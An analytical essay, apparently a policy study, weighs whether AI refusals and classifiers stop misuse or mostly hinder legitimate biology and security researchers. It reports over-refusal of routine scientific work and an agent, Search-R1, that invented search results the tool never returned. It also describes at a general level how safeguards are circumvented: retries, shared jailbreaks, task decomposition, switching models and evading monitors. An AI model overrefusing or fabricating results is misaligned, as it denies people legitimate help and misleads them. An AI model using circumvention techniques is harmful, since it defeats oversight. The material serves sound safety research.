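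In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models about a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The comparison cost $4.59. The refusal did Constantinides and Quick very little harm, since they already had an answer from Opus 5. They advise researchers in fields that Anthropic's classifiers flag as risky to find a backup model.

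The other account, a forum post titled *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, concerns more consequential work. Its author was responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines. The researcher reports that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help with the design, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped substantially more, and that the researcher completed the design step with it.

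In all three cases, including Hugging Face, the refused users got help from another model. This is weak evidence against the premise as critics usually word it. Someone who abandons a line of work after a refusal has less to post about, so personal accounts will overrepresent people who found a workaround. These accounts also don't show how well the substitute model handled harder questions.

Still, using another company's model breaks no rule, so a compliant researcher can do it as freely as an attacker. A more defensible version of the premise is that compliant researchers retry the model that refused them only a few times, while determined attackers retry it many times. This version can support most of the same argument, and its consequences can be calculated.

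### Two tries against fifty

Suppose a system refuses each try with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* tries fail is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose also that the researcher rephrases once and stops, for two tries in all, while the attacker makes 50.

| Chance that a try is refused | Researcher succeeds (2 tries) | Attacker succeeds (50 tries) | Gap in percentage points |
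|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | about 100% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 99.5% | 80.5 |
| 0.935 | 12.6% | 96.5% | 84 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 39.5% | 37.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The gap between them is *p*² − *p*<sup>50</sup>. It is widest where the derivative, 2*p* − 50*p*<sup>49</sup>, equals zero, which gives *p*<sup>48</sup> = 1/25, or *p* ≈ 0.935.

Critics are right about refusal probabilities below 0.935 but wrong about higher ones. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.935 cuts the researcher's chance of success from 75% to under 13%, while the attacker's barely changes. Raising it from 0.935 to 0.99 lowers the researcher's chance by another 11 points and the attacker's by 57. The gap between them is therefore widest when the system is partly strict, while a very reliable system stops nearly everybody, including the researcher.

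This assumes that the researcher and the attacker face the same refusal probability, as they would if they sent the same text. A more accurate classifier could distinguish between them. If it refused the researcher's requests 30% of the time and the attacker's 99.9% of the time, 91% of researchers would succeed within two tries, while about 5% of attackers would succeed within 50.

An attacker may also make more than 50 tries. Software can send requests automatically, and with 5,000 tries, an attacker has a 39% chance of success even if the refusal probability is 0.9999. A provider can limit the number of tries. If it bans an account after five flagged requests, an attacker facing a refusal probability of 0.99 gets five tries instead of 50, and the chance of success falls from 39.5% to 4.9%. The ban doesn't affect the researcher, who stops after two tries. An attacker with ten accounts would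 have 50 tries again, so the benefit of the limit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

The table doesn't show that a ban based on flag counts can hurt researchers who never retry a refused request, because their flags add up across different requests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, refusal rates on routine biology tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. At 40%, near the middle of that range, a researcher would collect five flags after 12 or 13 different requests, on average. To avoid banning honest biologists, a provider would have to distinguish repeated attempts at one refused request from scattered refusals across ordinary work.

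### When retries are not independent

A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it every time, so the attacker's 50 tries are not independent and help much less than the table indicates.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, varying the randomness of their answers. Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer). The rest got the same kind all 20 times, usually a refusal.

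An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often repeated tries succeed. For example, two systems could both refuse 99% of tries on average. The first gives every request a 1% chance on each try, so an attacker who tries 50 times succeeds 39.5% of the time. The second always refuses 98% of requests and refuses the other 2% half the time. An attacker with one particular request succeeds only if it belongs to that 2%, so even 50 tries can't raise the chance above 2%.

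The models gave inconsistent responses mostly to borderline prompts. In Larsen's closer analysis of one model, Llama 3.1, 89% of the copyright requests got inconsistent responses, compared with 22% of the hacking requests, and responses were more consistent when prompts contained obviously harmful words. If the same holds for biology, repeating a prompt would help a researcher with an ambiguous question more than an attacker who asks openly for something dangerous. However, Larsen tested only small models without separate filters. Filters probably make the outcome more repeatable, since a classifier that uses only the prompt should score the same text the same way each time.

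Refusals of automated agents are similarly concentrated in a small share of tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, on 89 tasks. Providers' safeguards intervened in 98 trials, all on 16 of those tasks. One security task triggered refusals from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers in every condition and repetition.

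Tries are also not independent when an attacker learns from each refusal and improves the odds of the next try. If an attacker learns from the first ten refusals to ask in a way that the system refuses only 90% of the time, the chance of success over 50 tries rises from 39.5% to almost 99%. A researcher who stops after two tries never learns enough to benefit. How often real attackers learn this quickly depends on their skill, which the formula does not include.

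### Agents that stop at the first refusal

People can rephrase a refused request, as the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study could. The researchers warn that an autonomous agent defending a network may not be able to, and that it may fail silently, leaving the system exposed while reporting the task as complete. They did not test this, but other work shows that refusals do end agents' tasks. In *Permission Denied*, agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, did not retry after a refusal by the provider, and each such refusal ended the trial. Twelve of the affected trials involved a protein-design task, all with Anthropic's safeguards. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, the testers chose to stop each attempt at the first refusal the software detected.

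Developers choose that limit, and they could instead program an agent to rephrase a refused request or pass it to another model. One refusal message in *Permission Denied* includes advice to set up a fallback model. Switching to another model from the same provider won't always work, since there was one task that every Claude model in the test refused.

An agent that carries on after a refusal may do worse than one that stops. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examined what agents do when they need a search tool to answer a question and the tool, rather than the model, refuses to return results. Two agents, built on Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B, declined to answer in about 80% of cases. A third, Search-R1, almost never declined; it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. A scientist who relied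 on such an agent would get an invented result and might not learn that the tool had refused the search.

Wrongful refusals are also more likely to stop a legitimate user's task when it has many steps. An attacker who makes 50 tries needs only one to succeed, while an agent that stops at the first refusal needs all 50 steps of its task to be accepted. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of steps, independently of one another, the agent has a 39.5% chance of being stopped before it finishes. An attacker has the same chance of succeeding in at least one of 50 independent tries if the system refuses 99% of them. Even a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% would stop about 5% of 50-step tasks.

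## Which attackers a model's safeguards stop

How often an attacker will try, and how much each failure teaches them, depends on who they are. The third premise, that determined attackers get equivalent help anyway, may be true of some of them and false of others. It helps to separate four kinds:

- An impulsive attacker asks in anger or out of curiosity and loses interest when no answer comes.
- A persistent novice has a goal and plenty of time, but little training and not much money.
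- A skilled criminal already earns a living from break-ins or fraud and uses a model to work faster.
- A state team has specialists, equipment and a budget, and could often do the work without a model.

All attackers except impulsive ones count as determined. In the simplest case, a determined attacker keeps trying to get past the refusal on the same model, but they can also split the task or switch to another model.

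Refusals probably stop most impulsive attackers, though the evidence is indirect. In the chat logs Kireyev studied, users tried a refused request again in only about 11% of refused conversations. Critics can accept this, since their fourth premise is that other attackers do most of the harm. That premise seems right in biology, because someone who gives up after one refusal would be unlikely to spend months in a laboratory. It is less obvious in cybersecurity, where an impulsive person with a capable hacking agent could do damage in an afternoon.

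### Novices with and without a model

The most detailed evidence on novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as film and English literature, alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one condition. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and ranged from multiple-choice questions to a virology design problem that allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could use several mid-2025 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

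With AI access, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large gain, roughly three and a half times, but the abstract's figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI access and 5.1% without it, while experts without it scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is uneven because novices could spend up to 90 minutes on a task, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

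AI access made no clear difference on the virology design problem. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for it, and they suspect this made the problem a test of reading rather than of finding the right literature.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar result for another written task. The odds of writing a feasible virology laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for non-experts with only the internet. Both results concern written work, and a laboratory trial is a better guide to what novices can physically do. But if models help novices this much with written work, a refusal they couldn't get around would deny them some help.

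According to the abstract of the novice study, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The body of the paper claims only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. An AI annotator tagged the free-text notes that participants wrote after each task. It applied a tag for difficulty with safeguards to 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% are the remaining participants.

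None of the questions that prompted those notes mentioned refusals. The closest one was about times when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A participant who was refused, rephrased the request and moved on without writing about it would count as having had no difficulty.

The tagging also looks unreliable. A separate tag for refusals by a model appeared in 24.7% of cases with AI access and 22.1% of cases without it, where there was no model to refuse. The published percentages for the AI condition fit counts out of 77, but the study had fewer than 77 participants, so each case may be one person's work on one benchmark.

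Many of the questions were also ones no safeguard should block. Two of the eight benchmarks test general biology skills and broad academic knowledge. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety level than its earlier models. When Zhang and colleagues gave the virology design problem to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts, so safeguards did react to some of the more sensitive material.

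The study therefore gives good evidence that models help novices with biology questions, but weak evidence about how well safeguards stop novices. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations, and it doesn't show that the safeguards worked either. A better test would restrict novices to one model, give them requests that the provider definitely intends to block, and count how many get a usable answer.

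### Misleading answers instead of refusals

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals. Attackers who get a refusal know they have hit a safeguard and look for a way around it, while a wrong answer could waste weeks of their time. Zhang and colleagues present this as something they observed, but no group in the study received deliberately misleading answers, so the study cannot compare the two.

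Its other results partly support both sides. Novices with AI access were overconfident. Those who said they were 100% sure averaged about 45% accuracy, so many of them would have believed a false answer. But the annotator found signs of checking the models' output in 83% of cases, and doubts about which model to trust in about half. An attacker who compares several models might notice that one disagrees with the rest, and a trained biologist would notice sooner than a novice.

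The larger problem is that a system whose filter can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker would mislead both. At the strictest setting in the earlier invented example, a system that lied instead of refusing would give false technical advice in response to 260 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful request it answered that way.

A researcher who is refused knows to ask a colleague or try another model, but one who is misled orders the materials, runs the experiment and perhaps blames their own technique when it fails. A false instruction could also be dangerous when someone is handling a pathogen or repairing a hospital's network. Once researchers in the field learned that a provider misled users, they would have to check every answer its models gave.

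Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred false answers to refusals, but they did not have to act on the answers. OpenAI's safe-completion method gives true but general information, which withholds detail from an attacker without deceiving anyone.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Attackers who stay with one model need a jailbreak, ideally a universal one. Several organizations measure how hard jailbreaks are to find. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours its experts need, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a later figure from the same team. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimates the cost to an attacker in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

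| Tester and system | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, first of two models | Biology | 10 minutes of expert time |
| UK AI Security Institute, model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours of expert time |
| UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's newest chatbot, May 2026 (The New York Times) | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Chemistry, biology and hacking | Under $300 each |
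| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemistry, biology and hacking | None found below an estimated $14,000 |
| Gray Swan, Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Biology | 6.2% chance per attempt |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Chemistry | 1.4% chance per attempt |

The critics are right that skilled people get past safeguards. When the institute published its trends report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied for the test. An attacker with only a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts,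 if the attempts were independent.

But the effort needed to break safeguards varies widely, and most of the variation seems to come from how much work a developer puts into them. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to break a model's protections against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break the same model's protections against other harmful content. Since the model and the testers were the same, the model's intelligence can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's work on a narrow set of requests.

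Part of that work is on classifiers. The institute lists Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, among the layers added before the improvement in biology. Being smarter does not by itself make a model much harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

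OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a large improvement from training the model itself. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and they don't cover new attacks that someone might invent. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving, because his own team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

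Seven hours of expert work is a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. A state team can easily spare the time. So can a criminal group that expects a large ransom, if it has somebody who can jailbreak a model, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, which is plausible, but it reports no test of this. FAR.AI's $14,000 is within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice in their safety case, but FAR.AI found nothing up to $14,000, so the real price may be much higher.

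Novices also don't have to find a jailbreak themselves. The experts behind the ten-minute result in the table were that fast because they used one that was already public. If a specialist spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 100 people, the cost works out to $140 per person. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how easily someone can use them, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A developer can limit the damage by quickly finding and closing shared jailbreaks, so how fast it does this may matter as much to a novice as how hard the jailbreak was to find.

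### Criminals and state teams

The richest public records of what actual attackers do, rather than what testers can do in a laboratory, come from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential harm.

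The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the accounts used the model to prepare for attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, the highest of any group in the analysis, compared with 46.8 overall.

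Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The scores measure how worrying an account was, not how much damage it did. Still, the result weakens any defence of the fourth premise that assumes nearly all harm comes from experts. If a model lets unskilled people run serious attacks, safeguards that stop only unskilled people prevent more harm than they used to.

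Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage operation used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals apparently linked to a group called ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Anthropic writes that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

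These groups evidently got a great deal of help despite the safeguards. The safeguards worked somewhat better in Yemen, where a team used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a rocket, which seems to have failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

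Only one attack in the report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This may be because their stricter safeguards work. But the public has no access to some of these models, and the report would not include attackers who got past the safeguards unnoticed.

These records support the fourth premise for cybersecurity in one respect, because the people who did serious damage were persistent, but the records don't support the idea that determined attackers are experts who need no help.

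### Five biology cases

The same report includes five cases of biological research, which are harder to classify. In each, users hid their location or obscured the purpose of their work.

1. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military research institute.
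2. A researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical.
3. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
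4. A researcher built a catalog of venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the declared goal of finding painkillers and other medicines.
5. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's safeguards did little to impede the fourth and fifth cases, which Anthropic says was by design. Its classifier was meant to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, while the people in these cases were specialists working on new compounds that might become drugs or poisons.

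Nobody outside these programs knows whether they were legitimate. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish that. When the company examined 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most to be ordinary civilian science.

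The critics' argument doesn't account for these people. They weren't compliant researchers, because they evaded the company's restrictions on where people may use its models, but they may not have been attackers either. If the influenza researcher was preparing for a natural pandemic, the classifiers slowed useful work. If the work was meant for a weapon, the classifiers denied a state program the help of a stronger model. No one can say which happened, so the case can't be counted as either a harm or a benefit of the classifiers.

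The cases show that classifiers can deny skilled and persistent users the best help available from one company, which is more than the third premise allows. But the chikungunya researchers reached Claude through an intermediary that sent refused requests to another company's model, and their research continued to advance.

### Refusals as a detection signal

A refusal can be useful even when it doesn't stop the person who receives it. In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic still investigated because the combination of the request and the institution behind it was worrying, and found the intermediary, which served dozens of researchers.

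Repeated refusals can also change how a provider treats an account. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk and monitors more of the context for high-risk users. A provider that can identify suspicious accounts can therefore tighten the threshold for them and leave it looser for everyone else.

How well this works depends on how often the system wrongly refuses honest people. Suppose that 9,999 honest researchers and one attacker each send 20 requests, that the system refuses half of the attacker's, and that the provider investigates any account with at least five refusals. The attacker is then almost certain to come under investigation. The number of honest researchers who join them varies a great deal:

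| Share of honest requests refused | Honest researchers under investigation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 on average |
| 10% | About 430 |
| 40% | About 9,500 |

If a model refuses 2% of legitimate requests, the pattern of refusals identifies the attacker very well, although a single refusal does not, since about 3,300 honest researchers would also have at least one. At 40%, a rate within the range *BioSecBench-Refusal* found for routine biology, counting refusals is useless. Over-refusal therefore not only impedes research but also hides the pattern that would help a provider find attackers. For this reason alone, a threshold that is too strict can protect less than a looser one.

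The example assumes that all honest researchers face the same refusal rate, but refusals would fall mostly on virologists and others in sensitive fields, so investigators have to read what the requests were about. Attackers can also share or change accounts. The reseller in the smallpox-family case sent requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a count of refusals on that account would have combined those of every customer.

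Bans do not always last. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days and was soon using new subscriptions under new identities. The ban delayed the operator and gave Anthropic more to investigate, but the number of attackers banned is a poor measure of how many safeguards stop.

Disclosed cases can't be used to work out what share of attackers safeguards stop. That would require knowing how many attackers met a refusal and how many of those never got equivalent help. Twenty disclosed cases are equally consistent with a system that turned away 20,000 other attackers and one that missed 20,000. Investigators have little to examine when an attacker gives up after one refusal, and companies can't report attacks that nobody noticed. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail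 to classify, and Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse".

A provider could better estimate the share of attackers it stops by hiring people to act as attackers without telling its investigators. It would know how many people it hired, how skilled they were and what they asked for, so it could count how many got help and how many the investigators caught.

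## Splitting a task and switching to another model

An attacker can also avoid the refusal by splitting the task (decomposition) or switching models (substitution). Neither requires a jailbreak, so the hours and dollars that testers spend finding one are a poor measure of the effort these attackers need.

### Harm that no single question contains

Suppose a company is planning a surprise party in Lisbon, Porto, Madrid or Seville, and its chatbot refuses to tell the staff which city it is. One employee asks whether to pack a Portuguese phrasebook, and later asks whether the party is in a capital. If the chatbot answers yes to both, the employee can work out that the party is in Lisbon.

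A filter that checks one question at a time can't prevent this, because each answer alone still leaves two possible cities. The chatbot could refuse questions about phrasebooks, but most people who ask about them only want to know what to pack.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone like this employee an inferential adversary. A jailbreaker wants the system to produce forbidden text, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to know something and can work it out from permitted answers, so success is a matter of degree. Glukhov and colleagues measure it by how strongly the adversary believes the correct answer before and after the exchange:

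leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The phrasebook answer raises the employee's belief in Lisbon from 25% to 50%, which is a leak of 0.5 bits. The answer about the capital would leak the same amount on its own. Together they raise the belief to 100%, a leak of 2 bits. A rule that allowed any answer leaking less than 1 bit would therefore reveal the city, because each answer passes on its own.

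A rise in belief from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first leaves the adversary with almost nothing to act on. The formula therefore multiplies by the final belief, which makes the second rise score a hundred times higher.

Glukhov and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Harmless-looking subquestions leaked more information on average than a standard automated jailbreak, and the difference was statistically clear in three of four comparisons. The experiment shows that such leaks happen but not how much they matter, because guessing better on a multiple-choice question is far from being able to build a weapon. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that people can also combine models for misuse even when each model is safe on its own.

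Splitting a task has drawbacks for the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting benign tasks gave worse results than asking directly. Someone also has to decide which parts to ask for and put the answers together. This favors specialists over novices, but less than one might expect, because a small language model did this work in Glukhov and colleagues' tests.

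### What a guarantee would cost

To guarantee safety against inferential adversaries, a provider would have to cap the total information its answers leak, whatever the adversaries ask. Glukhov and colleagues analyze a system that treats each question separately, as it must if it can't tell that questions in different conversations come from the same person. They prove that if no single answer leaks more than ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for answers that depend on one another.

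Suppose the extra term is zero, and the provider wants ten answers together to leak no more than the most revealing answer would alone. It then has to cut the leakage of each answer to a tenth. One way to do this, which Glukhov and colleagues work out in detail, is to give the real answer with probability 1/10 and a blank otherwise. Honest people who ask the same questions then get a tenth of the usefulness, on average. With the same protection against 50 questions, they get a fiftieth.

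A cleverer system might do better than random blanks, but under any system that keeps to the cap, an honest user can, roughly speaking, learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer would point an adversary toward conclusions the provider doesn't mind. A vaccine researcher who needs nearly the same facts as an attacker therefore loses nearly everything, while someone asking about tomato blight loses little.

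These proofs cover the worst case, in which the adversary picks the most revealing questions possible. A provider that only wants to make decomposition slower and less reliable can sacrifice less usefulness. The same people still bear the loss, because most parts of a dangerous biology project are things that ordinary laboratories do every week. A filter strict enough to catch the individual parts will also refuse those laboratories.

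Wybitul would accept something close to this, with an exemption for users who verify their identity. He estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, the extra step would affect only 0.85% of all queries, and he notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. The figure is much less reassuring for a virologist than for a provider, since almost every question a virologist asks at work would be in that 0.85%. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all needed for harmless work, in which case restricting any of them would affect honest users.

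### Reading the questions together

The alternative is to judge requests together. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a system for doing this and cites benchmark evidence that filters without memory miss bad intent spread over several harmless-looking requests and also flag legitimate work that takes many steps.

The simplest version of the defense monitors one account at a time. The defense in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* evaluates each user's most suspicious prompts as a group. It stores these instead of the most recent prompts, so a long run of harmless questions doesn't push them out.

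However, attackers can open several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works across accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group accumulates enough weak signals, a language model reads the related exchanges together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

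They tested their monitor on simulated traffic in which harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1. To catch 85% of the split-up attacks, it had to refuse 4.3% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, had to refuse 9% to catch as many. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier, before they reached their most damaging stages.

The monitor halved over-refusals without losing protection, but 4.3% is still 43 times the 0.1% rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set several of Anthropic's classifiers. The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and in real traffic attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. The harmless conversations were mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so the test didn't measure how often the monitor would refuse a security team whose requests resemble an attack.

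Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. In the earlier calculation, an attacker who makes 50 tries has 50 chances of success, but if a monitor can connect the tries, each one also adds to the evidence against the attacker. Brown and colleagues say they haven't solved the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts can still finish some of the task.

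Reading requests together works best when they reveal a purpose that no single request shows. A series of questions that adds up to breaking into a named hospital's network has few innocent explanations, unless the hospital hired the person to test its security. In biology, a vaccine developer's questions may add up to a project that looks just like an attacker's, so even reading all of them wouldn't show which of the two is asking.

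### When another model will do

A provider can't monitor what an attacker sends to another company. But switching models gets around a refusal only if the other model will answer and is good enough to do the task.

In Constantinides and Quick's September 2026 comparison on bede.im, several models were willing and able to answer a question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The question concerned a method that uses saponin, a soap-like substance, to remove human DNA from a patient's sample and leave the microbes for sequencing. The models had to research how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in a salty solution. The mechanism is counterintuitive, and there is little published work on it.

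The four open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and effort setting. Quick rated every answer as highly factually accurate and deducted marks mainly for weak critical analysis, such as repeating dubious claims from the literature. A DeepSeek model earned one of the two top scores in three and a half minutes and cost five cents, compared with two cents for the refusal.

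Quick wrote the test's only question and also graded the answers. The same DeepSeek model scored 60% at a lower effort setting, so a ten-point gap between two models means little. The results can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that the refusal could only have stopped someone who didn't try a second model, since a good answer was available there for five cents.

### How far behind the substitutes are

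A saponin question is well within the reach of open-weight models, while other tasks are not. Several groups have estimated the lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open one matches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined one leading Chinese model the same month, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI keeps a running series of estimates, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists. The most recent figures come from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

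| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

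*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models' lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be a better estimate of the lag for an attacker with an unusual task.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much less the substitute model can do. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with the best American models on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91%, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and the other two scored 38% and 41%.

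The gap was wider still for the most serious outcome on that benchmark, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes as the strongest open-weight model at the time, and it achieved this on none of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In July 2026, a refusal from one of those closed models would have denied an attacker a capability that no open-weight model could replace.

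That advantage doesn't last. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than starting with no hint, because the fix shows where the flaw is, but it is still a serious capability in a model that anyone can now download.

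So premise 3 is true of switching for some requests and false for others, and the boundary moves every few months. Making a closed model refuse more of the questions that open-weight models already answer well mostly inconveniences people who don't switch. Refusals help most on tasks that only the newest closed models can do, where they delay attackers. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as a window in which defenders can prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, and few laboratories could develop and distribute a vaccine in four months, so a delay of that length helps less there unless the attacker gives up in the meantime.

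### Safeguards on models that anyone can change

Open-weight models have safeguards too, but weaker ones. SecureBio reports that the best of them refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous biology prompts, while the strictest closed models refused nearly all. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no bad purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

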